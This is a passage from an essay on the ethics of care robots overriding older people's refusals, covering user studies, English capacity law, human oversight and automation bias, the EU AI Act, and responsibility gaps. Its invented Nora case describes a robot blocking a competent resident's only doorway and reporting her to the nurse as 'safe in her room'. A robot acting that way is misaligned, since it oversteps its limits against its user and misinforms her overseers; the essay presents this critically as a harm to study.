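Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, look more closely at the case of Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen, but she has the robot fetch her drinks. Some participants worried that if the robot refused, she would go without and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to obey her. They add that a robot that does everything for Marie may leave her less able to live alone.

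Professional carers were more willing than the other groups to let a robot act against its user's wishes for the sake of safety. Bedaf and colleagues remark that older people weren't entirely consistent. They wanted the user to stay in control but also thought that someone who had agreed to have the robot should put up with some nagging.

These discussions show what people care about, but not how many hold each view. Draper and Sorell wrote the cases around their own list of values, and they admit that this probably biased the results. The older participants had to be free of cognitive decline, which excluded the people whose refusals are hardest to interpret.

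Draper and Sorell concluded from the discussions that safety might matter more than they had supposed. They would let a robot raise the alarm if missed medicine became dangerous, although this takes away some of the user's privacy and a freedom that other adults have. They would not let doctors search the robot's records without the patient's consent to check whether she had been honest about her tablets, because other patients can lie to their doctors and owning a robot shouldn't change that.

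This brings Draper and Sorell closer to the Andersons, since both would have a robot report a patient's dangerous refusal. But GenEth's clause allows a report about any harm that reaches its threshold, while Draper and Sorell would wait for a significant threat and give the patient a say beforehand in who is told.

### Experiments on robots that insist

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four larger experiments, with 2,150 participants in total. Participants read stories in which a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They preferred nurses who disobeyed and respected the refusal. They found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. Whether the story described the robot as competent, whether the patient later died, and whether a machine had given the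 order made no real difference.

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the carer did not use force, which makes it more relevant to the Andersons' robot. A human or robot carer either accepted a patient's refusal of medicine or put the patient's health first, and explained what the patient stood to gain or lose. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, again found it more acceptable to respect the refusal. They also thought the carer who did so was warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy.

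That last result should worry anyone who buys a care robot based on customer surveys, because people might rate a pushy robot as highly trustworthy even though they think it behaved less acceptably. The people who rate the robot may also not be the ones it pushes. In Soares and colleagues' sample, 43.9% had provided care to someone at home, but only 11.5% had needed such care themselves.

Older people and caregivers seem to want different things from a robot. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, a study of people who had just met a humanoid robot, found that older participants cared more than caregivers about controlling it and being able to switch it off.

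### What the law counts as competence

A robot that defers to competent people needs a criterion for competence. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides one. Carers must presume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and they may not infer that she lacks it merely from her age, appearance or condition. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her do so. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

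A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at one time, so an overseer can't settle the matter by recording her as competent when the robot arrives.

A 1994 case, decided before the Act, shows that a person with a serious mental illness and delusions can still be competent to refuse treatment. A 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate part of his gangrenous leg, although they thought he would probably die without the operation. He falsely believed that he'd had a great career in medicine. But he understood, believed and weighed what the doctors told him about his leg, so the High Court upheld his refusal. A robot that treated either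 his diagnosis or his delusion as proof of incompetence would have misjudged his competence.

Nothing in the Act stops a nurse from asking a competent patient to think again, so a robot's first reminders raise little difficulty. The presumption of competence matters when the robot has no information. The robot should then treat a refusal as competent, and anyone who wants to go beyond reminders must show that it is not.

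If a person lacks capacity, carers must act in her best interests, take her wishes and feelings into account, and consider whether something less restrictive would do. They may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is. Confining someone for long requires separate legal authority. The wishes of a person who lacks capacity may still prevail. In 2015 the Court of Protection refused to authorise an amputation for a 73-year-old man who lacked capacity to refuse it, largely because he opposed it so firmly.

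By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the convention argued in 2014 that poor mental capacity is never a reason to take away someone's legal right to decide. It wants supporters to replace substitute decision-makers. If supporters can't find out what a person wants even after serious efforts, the committee says they should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not what others think is good for her. Many governments don't accept this reading of Article 12.

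Suppose a woman with dementia refuses her tablet every morning but takes it happily after breakfast from a cup she recognises. Under both approaches, the robot should offer it that way before anyone questions her capacity. The approaches differ if she still refuses. English carers would ask whether she can weigh the decision and, if not, what would be best for her. The committee would ask what she has always wanted, and a lifelong dislike of sedatives could settle the matter. The committee's approach protects her more, but it helps less when a person's wishes conflict, as when someone clearly wants to live but won't accept insulin.

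### How much justification each override needs

The more an override takes out of a person's hands, the better the reason for it has to be. For a competent person, this suggests roughly the following order:

| Override | What might justify it |
|---|---|
| Pressing | She may lack an important fact, or the danger has grown since she refused |
| Reporting | She agreed to it in advance, or serious harm is close |
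| Withholding | The robot would have to help cause serious harm or wrong someone else |
| Physically preventing | Someone else is in danger, or there is no time to warn her of a hazard she hasn't noticed |

The Andersons' scores of −1 for warning and −2 for notifying fit this order. So does a 2020 survey by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite. In that survey, people's objections to a care robot's conduct depended on whether it repeated a request or gave medicine by force, and on how serious the patient's condition was.

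The order isn't strict, though, because nine reminders in an afternoon may be harder to bear than one discreet message to a nurse. How the robot presses also matters. Draper and Sorell want care robots to be persuasive, not persistent, and they object to the "let's do it together" tone that carers sometimes use. Offering to go along suits a man who is afraid of tripping in the park and would like an arm to hold, but it ignores his reason if he has said that he doesn't like walking in the rain.

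How serious it is for a robot to report on someone depends mainly on who receives the report. Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups were fairly relaxed about health professionals seeing medical information, but several thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should not see it. So if a robot can email only one person, it should probably email the nurse.

Withholding help is the hardest kind of case to classify, because its effect depends on what the person can do without the robot. A robot that refuses to order wine only inconveniences a man who can walk to the shop, but it decides what he drinks if he can't leave his chair. In the story about Louis, his daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks so that he would use a safer frame. Some participants accepted this because he could still get about. Without the frame, taking the sticks would have confined him to his chair as effectively as strapping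 him into it.

It is almost never right to physically stop a competent person from knowingly taking a risk that only they bear. John Stuart Mill discussed the nearest thing to an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, Mill thought, the risk is his to take. An unsteady man who insists on getting out of bed is in much the same position. A robot may steady him for a moment and tell him that the floor is wet. If he says he knows and wants to get up anyway, the robot should let go and offer him an arm.

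### When competence comes and goes

Many people who need care are competent only some of the time. An infection can leave an older person confused for a week, and some kinds of dementia vary from hour to hour. A robot that could detect these changes would help, but even an error rate that sounds low would produce many mistakes.

Suppose a woman is too confused to decide about her medicine on 5 days in 100, and a robot assesses her state correctly 90% of the time. Over 100 days, it would on average detect her confusion on 4.5 of those 5 days and wrongly classify her as confused on 9.5 of the other 95. She would therefore be able to decide on about two-thirds of the days when the robot classified her as incompetent (9.5 out of 14). That accuracy is good enough for asking a nurse to check on her, but not nearly good enough for ignoring what she says.

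A person could agree on a good day how the robot should act on her bad days. Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups often assumed that such an agreement already existed. Draper and Sorell propose that whoever supplies the robot should explain what it can do, ask the person which functions she wants, and tell her how to refuse or withdraw. She should have a trial period with the robot and perhaps another without it. She should normally be able to stop it from sharing information with particular people. If she keeps ignoring what she agreed to, someone should go through the record with her. She might then decide to cooperate or to give up the robot, or they might both find that the agreement was a bad one.

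They also consider letting her pause the monitoring briefly when she wants privacy, but an abusive carer could force her to pause it.

Consent of this kind means little if the alternative is frightening. One relative in a British group imagined people signing up for a robot "instead of going into a care home". Draper and Sorell had already noted the concern that "this or nothing" choices may undermine real willingness. By the Andersons' criteria, a decision made under heavy outside pressure isn't fully autonomous. They apply this test to a patient's refusals, and it should apply equally to the patient's consent to let a robot report those refusals.

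A competent person can also change her mind. If she agreed in March that the robot could report missed tablets and in June, while still competent, tells it to stop, the later decision should prevail. The agreement matters most once she can no longer decide. Under English law, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal if it is valid and covers the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. But she can't bind anyone to treat or restrain her later. A written wish that a robot should keep her from wandering would count as evidence of what she wanted, but her carers would still have to decide whether restraining her was in her best interests at the time.

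Philosophers disagree about whether the decisions a competent person makes about her own life should govern her care after dementia sets in. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1990s that they should, even if she now seems content with something else. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the person in front of them, who may no longer care about the values she once held. Suppose a woman agreed years ago that a robot could lift her into the bath whether or not she objected, and now she screams whenever it comes near her. On Dworkin's view, her earlier consent still carries great weight. But the robot can't tell whether she has forgotten what it is or is in pain from an injury that nobody has noticed. Any such agreement should require the robot to stop at once if she is distressed, and a carer in the room should decide whether the bath goes ahead.

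## Who supervises the overseer

The overseer of the Andersons' medication system, EthEl, may have only an email to go on, whereas a carer who stops a bath because a resident is screaming can see and hear her. Supervising EthEl also involves four separate jobs: judging the cases from which the computer learns its principle; entering the figures for each medicine's harm, benefit and timing; receiving the robot's reports; and deciding what to do about the patient.

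Ethicists did the first job. In the Andersons' Scientific American article, one person, typically a doctor, enters the figures, receives the emails and presumably decides what happens next. The Andersons divide the work a little in their care-home scenario, where a doctor supplies the information that a resident will soon be in pain and the robot reports the resident's refusal to a nurse.

A doctor who does all three of these jobs sets the threshold that determines what she hears about. Suppose she is thinking of a single missed tablet, so she enters no harm from missing an antidepressant and some benefit from taking it. EthEl will then never report a refusal, even if the patient stops taking the tablets altogether. Hearing nothing, the doctor will probably assume that all is well and leave the figures unchanged. If she had set them too high, she would soon have noticed because she would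 have received many unnecessary emails.

The doctor might also deal with those emails by lowering the figures for every medicine, and EthEl would treat a busy doctor's figures like any others. Splitting the work would be safer. A pharmacist could supply standard figures for each drug, the doctor could adjust them for a particular patient and record why, and the nurse on duty could receive the reports. But none of them would see the refusals that the robot should have reported but didn't.

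### Refusals nobody hears about

In the invented care home used earlier, residents refuse about five doses a day, or 500 in 100 days. If the robot reports 100 of these refusals and the nurses agree that 90 of the reports were worth making, the staff would think the robot was right nine times out of ten.

Suppose a reviewer picks 80 of the 400 unreported refusals at random and finds four that the robot should have reported. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests that the robot should have reported about 20 of the 400.

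| | Should be reported | Should stay private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reported it | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Robot kept quiet | about 20 | about 380 | 400 |

The robot missed about 20 of the roughly 110 refusals that needed a report, a miss rate of 18% that nobody could have worked out from the emails.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a system's wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Staff who rely on the robot to tell them about refusals are exposed to omission errors, which they can't prevent by reading its reports more carefully.

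The estimate of 20 is rough. Finding four missed refusals in a sample of 80 is compatible with a total of about 6 to 49, at 95% confidence, and even if the sample had contained none, there could still be up to about 15. A reviewer could get more from the same effort by checking every unreported refusal of insulin or heart medicine and only a few refusals of vitamins.

The sample would also miss refusals the robot never detected. If a resident hides a tablet under his tongue, the robot records it as taken, along with about 23,500 other doses in the same 100 days. To find these refusals, someone would have to count leftover tablets, look under pillows or, for some drugs, test the resident's blood.

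All this checking intrudes on residents' privacy. A woman who refuses a vitamin is entitled to expect that nobody will hear of it, but the review shows her refusal to a stranger. The home could remove names beforehand and tell residents about the review when the robot arrives. The reviewer should also be someone who didn't enter the figures, since a doctor who thought a drug unimportant when she entered them will probably think the same when she reviews a refusal of it.

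### How well people supervise machines

Even when the robot does send a report, the person who reads it may go along with it and disregard evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

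Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's feedback and could then change it. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

The most encouraging result comes from Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses of two treatments before seeing an AI's recommendation. Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% counting the times they asked for senior help. The nurse's attempts to argue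 for an unsafe dose changed a doctor's mind only 5% of the time.

But the unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors still let about one in six through. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. And they had advantages that EthEl's overseer lacks. They had examined the patient, were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. A doctor reading an email between appointments has probably not seen the patient that day.

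In both the radiography study and the sepsis study, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. This may partly explain why they resisted the machine's answer better than the radiologists did, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A care home could easily copy this. The robot would first report only that a resident had refused a named medicine, and the nurse would record how urgent she thought the refusal was before she saw the robot's assessment.

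Showing her the robot's reasons may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice. This complicates the Andersons' claim that one strength of their method is that the robot can cite the clause behind its action. The clause is useful, but it looks just as convincing when the doctor has typed the wrong figure.

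Too many reports cause the opposite problem. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Nurses in such units learn to ignore alarms, a habit known as alarm fatigue, and occasionally ignore one that matters. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 deaths from alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012.

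The hypothetical home has the same problem on a small scale. About 12 of the robot's 17 daily alarms would be false, so a sensible nurse would stop hurrying to answer the alarms.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that the great majority of the evidence shows people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors. He says that requiring them to try makes matters worse, because it makes the system seem safe to adopt and reduces the pressure on its vendors and the officials who chose it. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then submit its case for public review, before using the algorithm.

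Festor and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their results, that human oversight is important for safety. The two positions can be reconciled. Attentive doctors at a bedside caught most gross errors, which is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that a night nurse with 60 residents would catch subtle ones. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable for care homes too. Airports already test their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. A care home could tell the nurse that it runs similar tests, occasionally add a report about a fictional resident to her queue, and see whether she notices what is wrong with it.

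### When the overseer has other interests

All of this assumes that the overseer is trying to do right by the patient. Overseers also have other interests, and they can use the figures to pursue those interests without drawing attention.

An understaffed home has an easier night if residents take their sedatives. If the home rates the harm of missing a dose as considerable, the robot will press every resident who refuses and then report the refusal. The same home might underrate the harm of missing other medicines, because every report creates work and leaves a record inspectors could read.

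Homes had problems with such drugs long before robots. In a 2009 report for the British government, the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee estimated that about 180,000 people with dementia in the UK received antipsychotic drugs each year and that at most 36,000 of them benefited. Such prescribing has several causes, but a robot that followed up when people refused these drugs would have made them harder to avoid.

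Relatives may be kinder overseers but still bad ones. A son who feels guilty about living far away may want to hear about every refusal. A daughter who pays for the care or expects to inherit the house has a financial interest in what happens to her mother, even if she never acts on it.

Insurers have already used this kind of data. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, keeps paying for a sleep apnoea breathing machine after the first three months only if the patient has used it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights within a 30-day period. Many machines transmit their records automatically. A medication robot would produce a similar record of each tablet. If a man takes a drug he dislikes because he is afraid of losing his cover, his choice is not fully autonomous by the Andersons' definition.

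The software could easily record who changed a figure, when and why, and flag any sedative for which a home rates a missed dose as more dangerous than the pharmacist does. Keeping the records from insurers is harder, because a patient who needs insurance may have little choice but to share them.

### Operators who can see into the home

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries planned for 2026. If NEO can't do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee looks through the robot's cameras and controls its body. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. 1X said its operators couldn't take over without the owner's permission, and that owners could blur people in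 the picture and put parts of the home off limits.

Remote control has advantages for care. If someone falls at night, a person who can look around the room will probably judge the situation better than a robot that has to choose among fixed actions. The operator may also be the disabled person. Henry Evans, the assistive-robotics pioneer, has controlled robots remotely to do things for himself.

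An operator employed by the manufacturer has more power than EthEl's overseer. He can see the resident undressed, read the labels in her medicine cabinet and block her way to the door. He may work in another country, for a company that wants recordings to train its robots.

The owner's permission to record means little if the owner is a son and the person in the bath is his mother. Permission also doesn't ensure that the pictures stay private. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela, hired to label images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, had posted some of them in private social media groups, including images of a woman on the toilet. The people in the homes had agreed to be recorded, but not to have the images shared on social media.

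A resident should at least be able to tell from a light or a sound that a person is present, and to end the session herself. The robot should keep a record of each session that the operator can't edit. Outside an emergency, the operator shouldn't decide whether to override her. If she refuses a wash, he should stop and call someone who knows her.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. Stopping a care robot takes some thought, because a reminder robot that stops leaves residents without reminders, and a lifting robot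 can't just stop moving while it is holding someone.

The maker must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, given how much even very experienced radiologists were misled by wrong suggestions.

*Article 26*, in the same European Commission text, covers deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A home that sent all its reports to a nurse with no time to read them would arguably break this rule. Deployers must also make sure that the input data they control, which could well include the doctor's figures, are relevant, and they must keep the system's logs for at least six months. In the invented home, six months of logs would cover about 900 refusals, if the logs recorded them, but neither article requires anyone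 to take a sample.

Whether a care robot is high-risk depends mainly on what kind of product it is. Recital 47, part of the Act's preamble, names robots for "personal assistance and care" among the machines that should operate safely, but a recital doesn't classify anything. A robot covered by EU product-safety law is high-risk if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body must assess the product.

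The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a false negative as a possible malfunction. Software that failed to report a dangerous refusal might therefore count as a safety component, even if its maker sold it as a convenience. They exclude reputational harm and inconvenience, so a robot that told the doctor too much would probably not qualify on that ground. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, lists patients' autonomy and dignity among the unresolved issues that social robots raise in therapy. A classification built around safety does little to protect either.

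The duties differ by category:

| Kind of robot | Design for oversight (Article 14) | Trained overseers (Article 26) | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery with high-risk AI | Through machinery rules not yet written | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | Probably | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
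| Simple self-certified medical device | No | No | – |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, days before some of them were due to start. Neither article applies yet to any care home in the EU. Every deployer already has a more modest duty to take measures that support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the regulation nobody has to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

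The regulation also moved machinery, which probably includes most lifting robots, out of the Act's main regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the Act's design requirements into machinery law instead, so makers will have to build lifting robots that people can supervise. But Article 26 isn't among the provisions to carry over, so the Act won't oblige a home to provide a trained person to supervise them, although national care law may.

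Medical devices stay under the full Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, notes that a pending revision of the medical-device rules could change this. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk class. A basic reminder robot may be one of these, or may not be a medical device at all.

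Two other gaps matter for vulnerable people. First, the definition of a deployer, which Taylor Wessing quotes in a guide to these duties, excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A woman who sets up a robot for her husband at home therefore has no duties under Article 26, though an agency that sent one would. Second, a manufacturer that sells a single unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date for compliance, 2 August 2030.

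### Who could do the checking

Inspectors are the obvious people to check a care home's overseers, because they can already walk in and ask for records. They could compare a home's figures with similar homes' and draw the sample of unreported refusals themselves. But they visit rarely. In 2024 Penny Dash's interim review of the Care Quality Commission, England's regulator, found that about one in five of the places the regulator could inspect had never received a rating, and that one social care rating dated from 2015. Inspectors would also need training to read a robot's logs, and in most countries they have no routine role in private homes.

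Clinical ethics committees have the expertise to judge whether a principle is sound. They could review the training cases, question the figures for sedatives and settle recurring disputes, such as how long to wait before reporting a man who has refused on religious grounds. They are too slow to review individual reports, and most are based in hospitals. If a committee's members also helped to write the principle, somebody else should review it.

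Independent advocates take the resident's side, which inspectors and committees aren't meant to do. In England, the Mental Capacity Act gives some people who lack capacity an advocate who can meet them in private and examine relevant records. The right mainly covers people who face serious medical treatment or a long-term move and have no suitable friend or relative to consult. Daily reports from a robot of a woman's refusals, even for a month, wouldn't normally trigger it. A modest reform would let repeated reports, or any use of physical restraint, bring in an advocate.

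Of these candidates, only the patient is always there. She knows whether she took the tablet, why she refused it if she did, and whether the robot reminded her too often. European data-protection law gives her a right to see the personal data a care home holds about her and to have errors corrected, but the home can normally take a month to reply. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, which don't include medication reminders as such.

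A better arrangement would have the robot read its report to her before sending it. She could then add "I took it an hour ago" or "I've discussed this with Dr Patel", and the nurse would see both versions. If serious harm were imminent, the robot would send the report at once and show it to her afterwards. An advocate should also see reports about patients who can't follow them or are too frightened of the staff to dispute them. The reviewer who samples unreported refusals could also talk to a few residents each time, including some the robot has never reported.

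## Who answers for a wrong override

A resident can correct a robot's report if she sees it before it goes out, but if the robot physically stops her from doing something, she can only complain afterwards. She may want an explanation, an apology, money for an injury or a promise that it won't happen again, and each of these may be owed by a different person.

### A blocked doorway

In an invented case, Nora is 79, fully competent, and lives in a care home with 60 residents. At two in the morning she wants a cup of tea. She can find only one slipper, so she limps towards the door. The home's robot rolls into the doorway and tells her to go back to bed. She tells it to move, but it stays, and the room has no other exit. After 25 minutes she tries to squeeze past, trips over the robot's base and breaks her wrist.

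The robot's developer had taken the principle that the Andersons' program GenEth produced for medication reminders and replaced "notify the overseer" with "block the door". The robot predicts harm if a resident is recorded as likely to fall and its camera detects an unsteady walk. Blocking the door then scores +1 for minimising harm, and letting her through scores −1. The difference of 2 satisfies the principle's first clause, which does not depend on autonomy. The robot messages the nurse on duty, who is also its overseer, that Nora is "safe in her room".

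| Party | What it contributed | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | Judged the cases behind the clause, all about reporting missed medicine | Very little, unless the developer told them about the new use |
| Developer | Reused the clause for doors and trained the camera software | That the clause ignores autonomy, and how often the software misreads a limp |
| Maker | Tested the robot for collisions and sold it with door-blocking switched on | That a robot in the only doorway confines the person inside |
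| Care home | Left one nurse in charge at night and never asked what "fall prevention" involved | That the nurse couldn't reach everyone quickly |
| Overseer | Recorded a high risk of falling when Nora had an infection, and never changed it | That Nora had recovered |
| Robot | Stood in the doorway | Nothing, in the sense that matters for blame |

Most of these contributions would have been harmless alone. Nora would probably have had her tea if there had been an up-to-date record, a second slipper or a second nurse.

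### Whether anyone had enough control

People are usually responsible only for what they know about and control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains how an operating manual divides responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't.

Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, a problem he calls the responsibility gap.

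Nora's robot follows a learned principle, but most of what went wrong falls outside the responsibility gap. The developer finalized the principle's clauses before the robot went on sale, and Matthias makes an exception for programs built from explicit rules. Programmers may not follow every step such a program takes, but "we can always check the stored information" and correct it. Anyone who read the first clause could have seen that it would let the robot confine a competent woman.

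The camera software is a better candidate, since a neural network has no list of rules to read. Nobody could have predicted that a missing slipper would set off the robot that night, but the developer could have measured how often the software mistakes a limp for unsteadiness. The developer could also have foreseen that someone might get hurt trying to get past a barrier. Between 1985 and the start of 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of 803 incidents in which beds with rails trapped, entangled or strangled patients, and 480 of those patients died.

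Matthias expects learning machines to make mistakes, but thinks society can't do without these machines because simpler ones can't handle the same tasks. That is plausible for exploring Mars, one of his examples, but a care home can manage without a robot that blocks doors. The robot could have switched on a light and called the nurse. Whoever chose to give an unreliable machine the power to confine people had control over that choice.

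The gap would be wider if the robot had kept learning in the home. It might have tried standing in different places at night and found that residents fell less often when it stood in their doorways. Nobody would then have written a rule telling it to stand there. A maker can prevent this by freezing the software before sale, though the robot would then be slower to adapt to the people it looks after.

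### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability, or blame. This gap arises when people contribute to a harm but each has a good excuse. Nora's nurse didn't know about the clause, and the developer didn't know that Nora's record was out of date. People in large organisations had excuses like these long before AI, and philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

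The second gap is in what one person can explain to another. When Nora asks why she couldn't leave her room, the nurse can only say that the robot sometimes does that. The third gap is in what can be explained to the public. If a council runs the home and a private company keeps the software secret, neither Nora's family nor the voters can find out how the robot decides whom to confine.

The fourth gap occurs before anything goes wrong, when people don't see preventing a harm as part of their job, or are unable to prevent it. The maker was thinking about collisions and the home was thinking about staffing, so nobody asked whether the robot could lock someone in. This gap matters most in Nora's case, because closing it would have prevented the accident.

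Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to design the whole arrangement, including the people, so that at least one person understands what the machine can do and knows that they may have to answer for it. Nobody in Nora's case met both conditions. The developer understood the clause but had never heard of Nora, and Nora's nurse had never seen the clause. A manager who asked for a demonstration before switching on "fall prevention" would have learned enough to be answerable for it.

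### Blame for the nearest person

The home might first discipline the nurse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in her position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of that water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost its coolant. Nora's nurse had similarly misleading information in the message that Nora was safe.

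Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When she wrote, the safety driver faced possible charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one bored person to catch the car's mistakes.

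The nurse was at fault too, since she left an old entry in Nora's record. Elish argues that the nearest person can get nearly all the blame, even for a small mistake. In a care home, that person may even be the resident. The home might say Nora caused her own injury by trying to squeeze past a machine that was there to protect her.

### The case against a gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. As John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame.

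The first half of this argument fits most of Nora's case, since people made each of the important choices. The second half is hasty, because even if no one could have foreseen the camera's error and Nora would be wrong to blame the developer, she could still reasonably ask the developer what had happened and expect some help.

Tigard suggests that we can respond to a machine's mistakes by taking measures against its designers, programmers or users. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that it is hard to match those measures to the harm if nobody can see how a neural network produced it. Nora's injury depended on both a camera error and an old record, so penalizing only the developer for the camera error, or only the nurse for the record, would address just one of the causes.

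*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that we manage to hold people responsible even though they often act without full knowledge or control, but says that he doesn't explain what justifies this. It suggests that holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. For example, a developer who has to explain Nora's accident to her will probably test the next robot on people who limp.

The most useful reply for Nora comes from Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, who thinks accidents with AI leave too many people responsible. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but if the parents ask, he owes them an account of what he did, even if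 he can only say that he did his best and couldn't stop in time.

By this test, the developer, the maker, the home and the nurse must all answer to Nora. The ethicists probably don't have to, because they judged whether a robot should report a missed pill and had no clear duty to foresee that someone would apply their answers to doors. If they knew about the new use and kept quiet, they would have to answer too. The robot can't answer to her. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that holding something responsible is pointless if other people's reactions can't affect it.

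Kiener acknowledges that so much responsibility is hard to deal with in practice. Nora could get four sincere explanations, each mentioning the other three parties. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares such situations to the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers hadn't fitted a warning light. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Nora's case is much closer to the ferry disaster than to Matthias's galloping dog.

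Danaher himself thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because machines could spare people from making tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. His argument might apply to a robot that has to ration medicine, but it doesn't apply to Nora's case, because letting her make tea was not a tragic choice.

### What a clause can show

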